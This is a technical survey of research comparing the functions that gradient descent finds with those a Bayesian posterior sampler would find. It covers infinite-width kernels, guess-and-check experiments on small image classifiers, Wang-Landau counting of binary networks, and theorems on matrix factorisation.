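# Functions that gradient descent finds and Bayesian sampling almost never would

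## Two ways to pick a function that fits the data

An artificial neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples, the training set. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so many different weight settings match every example, and these settings can give different outputs for inputs outside the training set. In practice, engineers pick one by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common variant, computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

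Another procedure uses no gradients. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the resulting network fits the training set, and repeats until one does. This amounts to sampling from a Bayesian posterior. The random draws express what the network is likely to compute before any data arrive (the prior), and the check conditions on the data. No one could train a large network this way, because finding a fit would take astronomically long. The procedure is useful as a standard of comparison because its choice among fitting functions depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. If gradient descent ends at the same functions with about the same frequencies, one can predict the outcome of training from the architecture and the data. Otherwise, one also needs to know the path that training takes.

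### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes a weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. The map is many-to-one. Exchanging two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged (Smith and Le, 2017, *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*), and a layer of 40 units has about 8 × 10^47 orderings. In networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the function unchanged.

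Reordering units multiplies the weight volume of every function by the same factor, so it cannot by itself make one function more common than another. Slack in the weights can, because a function that needs only a few units leaves the remaining weights free to vary without effect. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem based on this intuition. It assumes that a small ReLU network of width w and depth d explains the data, and that the weights of a larger network, of width W and depth D, are drawn uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit n examples. The small network corresponds to an exponentially large volume of settings in the large one, and once n is well above wWD, this volume is much larger than that of the settings that fit but generalise badly. The probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. Since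 the large network has on the order of W²D weights, the bound can be informative with many fewer examples than weights.

How unequal the functions are shows up most clearly in a network small enough for counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues took one with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a binary output. Such a network can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions of its inputs. They drew up to 10^10 weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fell off in inverse proportion to rank, and if that pattern holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. (The span is an extrapolation, as a sample of 10^10 can resolve only about ten.) The common functions all had short descriptions, in line with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

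P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. Changing the distribution of the random weights had little effect on the overall curve.

### Three probabilities and a ratio

Three quantities make the comparison between sampler and optimiser exact. The definitions follow Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. The prior mass of a function f is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes it:

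P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

The density p(θ) is the one from which the weights come, and the bracket equals 1 when θ computes f and 0 otherwise. The posterior probability of f, given a training set S, rescales the prior mass among the functions that fit:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not

The denominator P(S) is the total prior mass of all functions that fit S. It is the same for every f, so differences in posterior probability among fitting functions come entirely from the prior. The optimiser probability replaces the random draw with a training run:

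P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[f_θ' = f] P_OPT(θ'|θ, S) p(θ) dθ dθ'

In words, this is how often a network trained from random weights θ until it fits S ends with weights θ' that compute f. The result depends on when training stops. In most of their experiments, Mingard and colleagues stopped at the first full pass through the data with no training errors, and they discarded runs that never reached that point.

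The selection ratio of a function f is P_OPT(f|S) divided by P_B(f|S). It equals 1 when the optimiser reaches f as often as a posterior sampler would.

Suppose that only two functions fit the data, A with prior mass 10^-6 and B with prior mass 10^-9. The posterior odds are then 1000 to 1 in favour of A. A sampler drawing from the prior would need about a million draws to find a fit, and about one fit in a thousand would be B. Now suppose that 90% of training runs end at B and 10% at A. The selection ratio, which is a function's share of training runs divided by its posterior probability, is about 900 for B and 0.1 for A. The odds of B against A are 1 to 1000 under the posterior and 9 to 1 under training, a factor of 9000. This factor is more robust than either selection ratio. If other functions also fit the data, the total prior mass of the fitting functions, P(S), grows and both ratios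 rise in proportion, so their quotient doesn't change.

Two networks with real-valued weights almost never agree exactly on every possible input, so Mingard and colleagues count them as the same function if they give the same labels to a fixed test set, typically 100 images in two classes. All their probabilities are relative to that test set, and doubling its size roughly squares the number of samples needed.

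### Guess-and-check and the volume hypothesis

Researchers call the draw-and-test procedure guess-and-check, and each success is one exact draw from the posterior. The average number of draws is 1/P(S). Since P(S) includes the prior mass of the true function, this average is at most one divided by that mass. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses this bound to explain how blind guessing can generalise. If the true function has a large prior mass, the procedure stops after trying few alternatives. It then behaves like a search through a short list of candidates, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

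The volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, says that networks generalise because well-generalising solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data, whatever the optimiser. Pakman and colleagues likewise define it by the volume of weights with low test error among those with zero training error. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the same name for claims about the optimiser. Their strongest version says that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, which they consider probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version more realistic. It says that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the prior measure of its basin, the entire region of weight space that flows towards it, even if training favours some points over others within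 a basin. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) qualifies the hypothesis by allowing individual minima to be small, provided that many separate minima generalise equally well.

The volume hypothesis, in the sense of Pakman and colleagues, can hold even when the selection ratios are far from 1, because guess-and-check might generalise well on some task while SGD ends at different functions that generalise equally well. Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on the setting. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that it fails for matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a network, when the width is large compared with the depth. Pakman and colleagues object more fundamentally that a training set alone does not determine what generalises well, since that depends on which function supplies the test labels. They consider the prior's bias towards simple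 functions better defined, and regard large volumes for good solutions as one of its consequences.

### Why a tiny prior mass is not yet a divergence

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of drawing Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, from its own initialisation distribution at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a one followed by 360 million zeros. This estimate does not prove that gradient descent found something a sampler never would, and the way they obtained it helps to show why.

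They begin with the trained weights, which they call the anchor, and measure how far another network's behaviour departs from the anchor's. For Pythia, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, averaged over sample text, with a cutoff of 0.01 nats. The anchor's neighbourhood is the set of weights reachable from it along a straight line without crossing the cutoff (a star domain). Its local volume is the probability that a random initialisation falls inside. To estimate this volume, they pick random directions from the anchor, find the distance along each at which the divergence reaches the cutoff, and combine these distances. One can also define the neighbourhood by a cutoff on the loss, which relates it more directly to fitting the data but makes the region harder to measure.

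The absolute figure depends heavily on these choices. In Scherlis and Belrose's measurements, the volume shrank roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. For about 31 million weights, a cutoff ten times stricter would reduce the volume by some 15 million further orders of magnitude. The neighbourhood also leaves out reordered copies of the same network elsewhere in weight space. The estimator tends to come out too low because most of the volume comes from a few rare directions in which the region extends very far. Scherlis and Belrose partly correct for this by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it remains unclear how far the estimate is from the true value.

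Even an exact figure for the prior mass of Pythia's neighbourhood could not show by itself whether training diverges from Bayesian sampling. Any network that models the same text equally well has to meet a very large number of constraints, and a random draw from the prior almost never meets them. A posterior sampler considers only functions that fit the data, so the improbability they share cancels out. To detect a divergence, we have to compare Pythia with other functions that also fit. If one of them has prior mass 10^(−3.5 × 10^8), the posterior favours it over Pythia's neighbourhood by a factor of 10^(10^7), and a training procedure that regularly ends at Pythia is not following the posterior. If all the others are much rarer than Pythia, the sampler would end at Pythia too.

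### Infinite width and fixed features

P_B can't be measured directly for most networks, so much of the evidence relies on the limit of infinitely wide layers, where it can be computed. Under the standard scaling, each weight has a random value with variance inversely proportional to the number of units feeding into its layer. The output is then a sum of many small random terms, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the layers widen. Neal proved in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) summarises how later work extended the result to deep and recurrent networks and derived corresponding kernels for transformers. How quickly finite networks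 approach the limit is less well understood.

The limit goes by the name of neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). With outputs centred at zero, a kernel determines it completely:

K(x, x') = E[f(x) f(x')]

The kernel K is the product of a network's outputs at two inputs, averaged over random weights. Conditioning on training inputs X with real-valued labels Y requires only linear algebra, and the posterior mean at a new input x is K(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 Y. One can therefore sample from the posterior without drawing networks that fail to fit the data.

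Gradient descent has its own infinite-width limit. A training step on one example changes the output at other inputs too, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures by how much:

Θ(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x')

The gradients are with respect to all the weights, so Θ is large when the weight changes that move the output at x' also move it at x. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that training then follows a model linear in the weights. With squared error, the average prediction at the end of training is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)^-1 Y, the same formula as before with a different kernel.

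In both limits, the hidden features do not adapt to the task, for much the same reason. When very many units feed the output, a tiny coordinated change in each is enough to fit the labels. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits and found that the relative change in the weights fell as one over the square root of the width for the input and output weights, and as one over the width for the weights in between. On the Bayesian side, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that every weight except the bias of the output layer has the same limiting distribution before and after conditioning on the data. The units within a layer are interchangeable, so the data cannot move any single one far from its prior. In the limit, the hidden layers have the same random features whether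 the labels are real or shuffled, and only the way the network combines those features differs.

In the lazy regime, a term Lee and colleagues take from Chizat and co-authors, the hidden representation barely changes during training. In the feature-learning regime, it changes to suit the task. Width alone does not determine the regime. A separate line of theory studies networks with one hidden layer whose output is divided by the width n instead of its square root. The distribution of their weights evolves during training even as the width goes to infinity.

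Lazy training is not equivalent to posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues found that gradient descent at infinite width produces draws from a Gaussian process, but in general that process is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. It does match the NNGP posterior when only the last layer is trained, to convergence, or when the kernels are proportional, as in a network with no nonlinearity and no biases. Lazy training can therefore produce a selection ratio other than 1, so such a ratio doesn't prove feature learning.

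### Three posteriors under one name

Work on this question compares trained networks with "the posterior", which can mean any of three objects. The NNGP posterior, which describes an infinitely wide network with fixed features, is used most often because it is the easiest to compute.

The weight posterior of a finite network describes the network someone would actually train. Hron and colleagues sampled it exactly on a toy problem by drawing weights from the prior and accepting each draw with a probability that fell as its squared error rose. Out of two million proposals, they accepted 3,187 at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000. As the networks widened, their predictions became indistinguishable from those of the NNGP and remained clearly different from those of the NTK. The paper's theorem guarantees convergence to the NNGP posterior in the limit of infinite width. At ordinary widths, the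 features can respond to the data, and the finite network's posterior may rank functions differently from the NNGP's.

Then there is the tempered posterior, which raises the ordinary one to a power set by a temperature T. In the form that *Priors Matter* (2025) uses, its density over weights is

p_T(θ|S) ∝ [p(S|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate it around the best-scoring weights. Bayesian neural networks sometimes predict better at T below 1, in both regression and classification, and *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) describes the many attempts to explain or remove this "cold posterior effect". A thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different likelihood and prior. In the exact-fit setting, for example, the likelihood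 takes only the values 0 and 1, so raising it to the power 1/T doesn't change it, while a Gaussian prior with variance σ² becomes one with variance Tσ². Cooling is then equivalent to drawing smaller initial weights, which can change the prior mass of every function.

SGD has something like a temperature, because random batches add noise to each step. Smith and Le estimate the scale of this noise as about εN/B, where ε is the learning rate, N is the training set size and B is the batch size. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, SGD would, given enough time, sample weights from a posterior distribution. But batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so SGD is not equivalent to sampling from that posterior.

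Evidence that gradient descent diverges from the NNGP posterior does not establish that it diverges from the posterior of the finite network being trained. Training might regularly end at a function that is rare under the NNGP because random features express it poorly, yet exact Bayesian sampling of a finite network of the same shape might also produce that function often. Similarly, a match with a cold posterior does not establish a match with the posterior at T = 1.

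### The claim under test

The strongest evidence that the optimiser behaves like a sampler comes from Mingard and colleagues. For each task they trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks from new random starts, recorded the function each run ended at, and compared how often each function appeared with NNGP estimates of P_B. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The test images can be labelled in about 10^30 ways. They drew a million samples each from SGD and the NNGP, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both. For these common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP.

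Strong correlations also appeared with convolutional networks on images of clothing, with a recurrent network on film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main reason networks generalise. They treat the effects of optimiser, batch size and learning rate as second-order.

The result is impressive within the range tested, but a million runs cannot measure the frequency of a function that training reaches once in a billion. For rare functions the agreement is therefore a conjecture, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge. They use the NNGP as their reference and chose wide layers to stay close to it. Pakman and colleagues object that such approximations do not directly apply to finite, practical networks. Mingard and colleagues themselves cite Wenzel and co-authors, who found larger differences when they used Monte Carlo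 sampling to approximate the posterior of finite networks.

The headline correlation in the main experiment also obscures a tail of functions that SGD found and posterior sampling did not. The 913 functions found by both SGD and NNGP sampling held 99.96% of the NNGP's probability but 97.70% of SGD's. The remaining 2.3% of training runs ended at functions that never appeared in a million posterior draws.

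The NTK is supposed to approximate gradient descent, but it matched SGD less well than the NNGP did. Even with ten million samples, the functions it produced covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitesimal learning rate of the NTK limit is the cause, but they had not confirmed this.

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement heuristically. Each function occupies some volume of weight space and has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, basin sizes should roughly follow, because other influences on training are too weak to reverse such gaps. The agreement should then weaken when the gaps shrink. The team shrank them by randomising 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less concentrated. On a test set of 50 images, the functions found by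 both methods held 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at one of them. The rest ended at functions absent from the posterior sample. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the NNGP.

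## Image classifiers trained on a few hundred examples

Mingard and colleagues took their posterior from an infinitely wide network. For a finite network, guess-and-check is feasible only on very small problems. Sorting 32 images into two classes by coin flips gets them all right about once in four billion attempts. With 600 images and ten classes, the chance falls to 10^-600. A random network's chance of fitting the data isn't exactly the same, but it also falls steeply with each added image. Researchers therefore either use only a few dozen images or estimate weight volumes indirectly.

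### Guess-and-check on up to 32 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They drew every weight uniformly between -1 and 1. According to their talk slides, the network was a LeNet, an early convolutional design, with more than 10,000 weights. The training sets held 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Such a network can fit its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so random fits were not guaranteed to generalise.

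Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights, sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared SGD with guess-and-check within each bin. Without this step, according to the slides, SGD would do much better, because most networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses. But a posterior sampler draws those higher-loss networks in proportion to their volume, so matching on loss discards most of its typical draws. Agreement within a low-loss bin therefore does not establish that SGD behaves like the sampler.

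Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of the remaining agreement to the starting weights in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When weights started between -1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD rose to 96.3% and guess-and-check stayed about the same. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies its training images correctly. The gradients then become tiny and training stalls while the decision boundary is still close to the training images.

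This result also rules out a general match between SGD and the posterior in this setting. A ReLU network without biases assigns the same labels when all the weights in a layer shrink by a common factor. Changing only the scale of each layer's uniform distribution therefore leaves every function's prior and posterior probabilities unchanged. SGD ended at very different functions depending on that scale, so the same posterior cannot match both outcomes. At the smaller scale, the average accuracies differ by 13.5 points. Since accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, at least 13.5% of the probability would have to move between functions to turn SGD's distribution into the posterior.

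Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The length of training contributes to the gap but isn't its only cause. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first pass without errors. But after a single pass, SGD networks had losses similar to those of the guess-and-check networks and were already more accurate at a given loss.

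Widening the network improved SGD and left guess-and-check mostly unchanged. The probability that a random network fitted the data also stayed constant, so Peleg and Hein attribute the gain from width to the optimiser. Adding layers made guess-and-check consistently worse and SGD worse or no better, which they attribute to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had found that width also helped guess-and-check, but they compared networks at equal loss after dividing each network's output by the sizes of its weight matrices. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how sharply the output can change with the input, the trend reversed.

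### A contrary result from molecular simulation

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found that typical low-loss networks can generalise better than trained ones. They used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. On MNIST, with 250 training images and only 362 weights, the sampled networks reached an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for networks trained by SGD. The advantage shrank as the network widened. The published version (2026), in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, covers four tasks and also reports a larger advantage in narrow networks. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by members of the same team, reports an even more pronounced advantage in networks that generalise long after they fit their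 training data.

These findings support the volume hypothesis but not the claim that SGD samples from the posterior. A sampler would have done better than SGD on the MNIST task, so SGD must have favoured functions that generalise worse than the typical function that fits the training data.

### Counting weight settings with the Wang-Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the amount of data, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues many more. To test this, they had to work out where a posterior sampler would end up given hundreds of images in ten classes. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or -1, so that the possible networks could be counted.

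The base network has a convolutional layer with six filters, a hidden layer of 64 units and an output layer, with 75,958 weights in all. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer, bringing the total to 76,282 weights, and a wider one has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. The base network has 2^75,958 possible weight settings, a number with almost 23,000 digits. All settings are equally likely under the prior, so the volume of a region is the number of settings in it.

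Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which two physicists introduced in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy, estimates g with a random walk:

1. Give every pair (A, Q) the same initial estimate, g = 1, and a visit count of zero. Set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and compute the new pair (A', Q').
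3. Accept the flip with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A', Q')), using the current estimates. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the walk's current pair by f and add one to that pair's visit count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visit counts are nearly equal, for example until the least visited pair has 80% of the average. Then reset the counts, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when the logarithm of f reaches 2^-17.

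An unweighted walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common settings and almost never reach one that fits the data. Step 4 corrects this by making a pair harder to enter each time the walk visits it. Suppose one pair has a million times as many settings as another. The walk initially visits the larger pair far more often, so the estimate for that pair grows until the acceptance rule cancels its advantage. Once the walk visits both pairs equally often, their estimates must differ by a factor of about a million. With a large f, the estimates quickly reach the rough proportions, and smaller values refine them. The estimates give only ratios between counts, which are enough to compare fitting networks with one another.

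To make the calculation feasible, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors. They also restricted test accuracy to a ten-percentage-point window containing the most common value, which they found in trial runs. Four or six walkers explored overlapping parts of this range and periodically exchanged settings. Even so, the longest calculation took 645 hours, with 969 million steps per walker.

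The final step is to find the most common test accuracy among settings with no training errors. The number of such settings falls so quickly on either side of this accuracy that guess-and-check would almost certainly end near it. Pakman and colleagues therefore use it as the accuracy of random sampling.

### What happens to the gap as the data grow

Pakman and colleagues ran the three architectures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with 30, 300 or 600 training images split evenly among the ten classes. The table gives the base network's test accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, and each training method's lead over random sampling, in percentage points.

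| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training | Full-batch lead | Mini-batch lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 30.2 | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 13.5 | 6.7 |

The mini-batch method that Pakman and colleagues label "SGD" is BinaryConnect with the Adam optimiser, rather than plain SGD. A weight that must be either +1 or -1 cannot change in small gradient steps, so BinaryConnect stores a real number for each binary weight. The network computes with the signs of these numbers, and training adjusts the numbers themselves. Adam adapts the step size separately for each weight. The leads in the table therefore measure how far BinaryConnect with Adam departs from uniform sampling of binary weights.

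In all six combinations of architecture and dataset, gradient training's lead was much smaller at 600 images than at 30. Averaged over the six, the mini-batch lead fell from 23.2 points at 30 images to 10.2 at 300 and 8.5 at 600. Between 300 and 600 images, however, it rose in three of the six combinations: the deeper network on both datasets and the base network on Fashion-MNIST. The full-batch lead rose over that range only for the deeper network on MNIST, from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

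The three mini-batch rises are about a point or less, well within the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence of a reversal. This variation also makes it hard to tell whether the lead keeps shrinking or levels off after 300 images. On Fashion-MNIST, the base network with full-batch training scored 76.5% with 300 images and 76.4% with 600, so its lead narrowed because sampling improved.

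Whether the advantage of full-batch training on MNIST shrank with more training images depends on whether one subtracts accuracies or divides error rates. A gap in percentage points cannot stay large as both methods approach 100% accuracy. But the base network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under full-batch training with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

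The accuracy gap can shrink without the selection ratio moving closer to 1. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak in the count of fitting networks became sharper with more data in every case, so a given distance from the peak became more improbable. If the logarithm of the count falls with the square of that distance, a roughly fivefold increase in curvature would make the base network's full-batch lead at 600 images as improbable under random sampling as its larger lead at 30. The counts don't show whether the curvature grew that much, because at 30 images every trained network's average accuracy was more than ten points above the peak, outside the window in which the researchers counted networks.

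Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more with more data. That fits their results up to 300 images, but the amount of data alone does not explain why the earlier studies' results differ. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for sampling with 250 MNIST images, while Pakman and colleagues found an advantage for gradient training in every case with 300 and 600 images.

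The number of images per weight may be a better explanation. Yang and colleagues had about 0.7 images per weight in their MNIST experiment, and Pakman and colleagues had at most 0.008. This would also fit the finding that sampling's advantage fades as networks widen, and the proof in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess-and-check gets worse as matrix factorisations widen. The evidence from the binary networks is mixed. Extra width raised the accuracy of random sampling in five of six comparisons, contrary to what Peleg and Hein found, but at 300 and 600 images mini-batch training's lead was always larger in the wider network than in the base one. The studies also differ in their optimisers and in whether weights are binary or continuous, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

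No one has made this measurement at the scale of modern models. Pakman and colleagues say they chose small binary networks to isolate geometric effects and did not aim to model large-scale training directly.

### Cold posteriors in larger networks

An earlier dispute about larger networks also concerned posterior samples that predicted worse than networks trained by SGD. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) reported that averaging the predictions of sampled networks gave systematically worse results than using a single network trained by SGD. The samples came from a Monte Carlo method that explores the posterior through a long sequence of small moves. Lowering the posterior temperature far below 1 significantly improved test accuracy for ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Averaging usually improves predictions, so the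 typical individual sample was probably even worse.

Later work weakened the case that the posterior itself was at fault. Izmailov and co-authors (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving over the loss surface to propose distant weight settings. At temperature 1, their samples predicted better than SGD on two networks that Wenzel and co-authors had also used, the ResNet-20 and a film-review classifier. They identified data augmentation, or training on altered copies of each image, as the key cause of the cold-posterior effect, which disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Altered copies are not independent observations, so one cannot simply add them to a Bayesian model as extra data.

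On the film reviews, the posterior average also beat an average over 50 independently trained networks. This comparison is more informative than one with a single network, because both sides benefit from averaging. It suggests that training and posterior sampling still favoured different functions, with the posterior's now giving better predictions.

Augmentation may not be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation, augmentation or the prior alone. Curation means selecting examples with clear labels, which makes the labels more reliable than the Bayesian model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect, and that researchers have struggled to determine when the effect occurs.

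Augmentation cannot account for the gap that Peleg and Hein found between SGD and guess-and-check, because they trained without it.

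## Low-rank matrices recovered from few measurements

Researchers had to estimate where a posterior sampler would end up on images, but they can prove it for matrix factorisation, a much simpler model. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues study how well guess-and-check recovers a hidden matrix from a few measurements. They prove that recovery gets worse with width and better with depth. To their knowledge, the width result is the first case in which guess-and-check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

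### The recovery problem

Every matrix is a sum of pieces, each a column vector times a row vector times a positive number called a singular value. The rank is the smallest number of pieces needed. A rank-one matrix is like a multiplication table, so nine numbers are enough to specify all 25 entries of a 5 by 5 one.

In matrix sensing, the learner has to recover a hidden low-rank matrix W* from measurements of the form

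y_i = ⟨A_i, W*⟩

The bracket multiplies each entry of a known matrix A_i by the corresponding entry of W* and adds up the results. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals one entry. Fifteen independent measurements of a 5 by 5 matrix leave 10 of its 25 dimensions undetermined, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements. W* can be recovered only because it has low rank.

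The learner represents its answer as a product of weight matrices, W = W_2 W_1. The inner dimension k is the width of the factorisation, and the number of factors d is its depth. This is a neural network without nonlinearities, although Alexander and colleagues also allow an activation function between the factors. Without one, the product can equal any 5 by 5 matrix if the width is at least 5, so the architecture does not force the answer to have low rank. The measurements are the training set and the product W is the function, since two weight settings with the same product give the same answer to every possible measurement. Comparing W with W* in the directions that the training measurements do not constrain tests generalisation.

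### Why width hurts guess-and-check

Suppose that all the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and that we divide the product by √k to keep its size constant. Each entry of W is then

W_ij = (1/√k) Σ_l a_il b_lj

where a and b are the entries of the two factors and l runs over the k hidden units. At width 1 the product always has rank one. Any two rows are multiples of each other, and W_11 W_22 equals W_12 W_21. Three of these four entries therefore determine the fourth (unless one is zero), and a sampler that fits them gets the last one right automatically.

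This relation weakens as the width k grows. The correlation between W_11 W_22 and W_12 W_21 is exactly 1/k, which is 1 at width 1 and 0.01 at width 100. As in other wide networks, the entries become jointly Gaussian in the limit of large k, by the central limit theorem. They are also uncorrelated, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. Because the entries have equal variance, the components of W along any set of perpendicular directions are independent too. In this limit, the 15 measurements give no information about the components in the other ten directions, which keep their prior distribution.

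The width theorem bounds how much fitting the measurements changes a random draw's chance of generalising. The probability of generalising to within a given error differs by at most O(1/√k) between a draw that fits the measurements to within a fixed tolerance and a draw made without using them. In the limit of large k, the data therefore do not help the sampler outside the directions they measure.

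By a rough calculation, the sampler would almost never find the hidden matrix, even if it fit the measurements perfectly. In the wide limit, with entries of variance one, each open direction has at most an 8% chance of landing within 0.1 of its correct value. The chance that all ten do, which is the posterior probability of a small region around the hidden matrix, is at most about 1 in 10^11.

### Why depth helps it

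The depth theorem applies when the factorisation has no activation functions and the hidden matrix has rank one. Alexander and colleagues draw Gaussian weights and normalise, because a long product of random matrices would otherwise tend to explode or vanish. They prove that guess-and-check then fails to generalise with probability O(1/d).

Each factor in a product of random matrices stretches some directions more than others. These differences compound, so the ratio of the largest singular value to the second grows exponentially with the number of factors. Deep products drawn from the prior are therefore nearly rank one, which matches the rank-one target W*. If the measurements can distinguish rank-one matrices from one another, a nearly rank-one matrix that fits them must be close to W*.

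The depth this takes depends on the width. For square Gaussian factors of size k, a standard calculation shows that the ratio of the first two singular values has a long-run growth rate of roughly 1/(2k) per layer. At k = 5 the ratio grows by about 15% per layer, so it takes about 33 layers to grow a hundredfold. At k = 100 it takes more than 900. Widening and deepening the factorisation therefore have opposite effects on the prior, and neither theorem determines what happens when both grow together.

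A rank-one matrix is also the easiest target for a deep sampler. If the prior concentrates on rank-one matrices, a hidden matrix with two equally strong rank-one components would become harder to find as depth increased.

### How gradient descent learns one direction at a time

Gradient descent can recover the low-rank matrix even when the prior does not favour it, provided that the weights start very small. The simplest case is one in which the learner observes the whole target. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved it for a linear network with one hidden layer. Consider a single singular direction of the target with strength s*, and let a and b be the strengths of that direction in the two factors. The network's own strength is s = ab. Following the gradient of the squared error gives

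da/dt = b(s* − ab) and db/dt = a(s* − ab)

Each factor learns at a speed proportional to the other. If a and b start equal, they remain equal, and the product obeys

ds/dt = 2s(s* − s)

The direction grows in proportion to its current strength as well as to the remaining error. Near zero it grows exponentially at rate 2s*, so strong directions take off first. Starting from s_0, the solution is

s(t) = s* / (1 + (s*/s_0 − 1) e^(−2s*t))

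The table follows two directions with target strengths 2 and 1, both starting from 0.001.

| Time | First direction (target 2) | Second direction (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| 3.45 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 5.0 | 2.00 | 0.96 |

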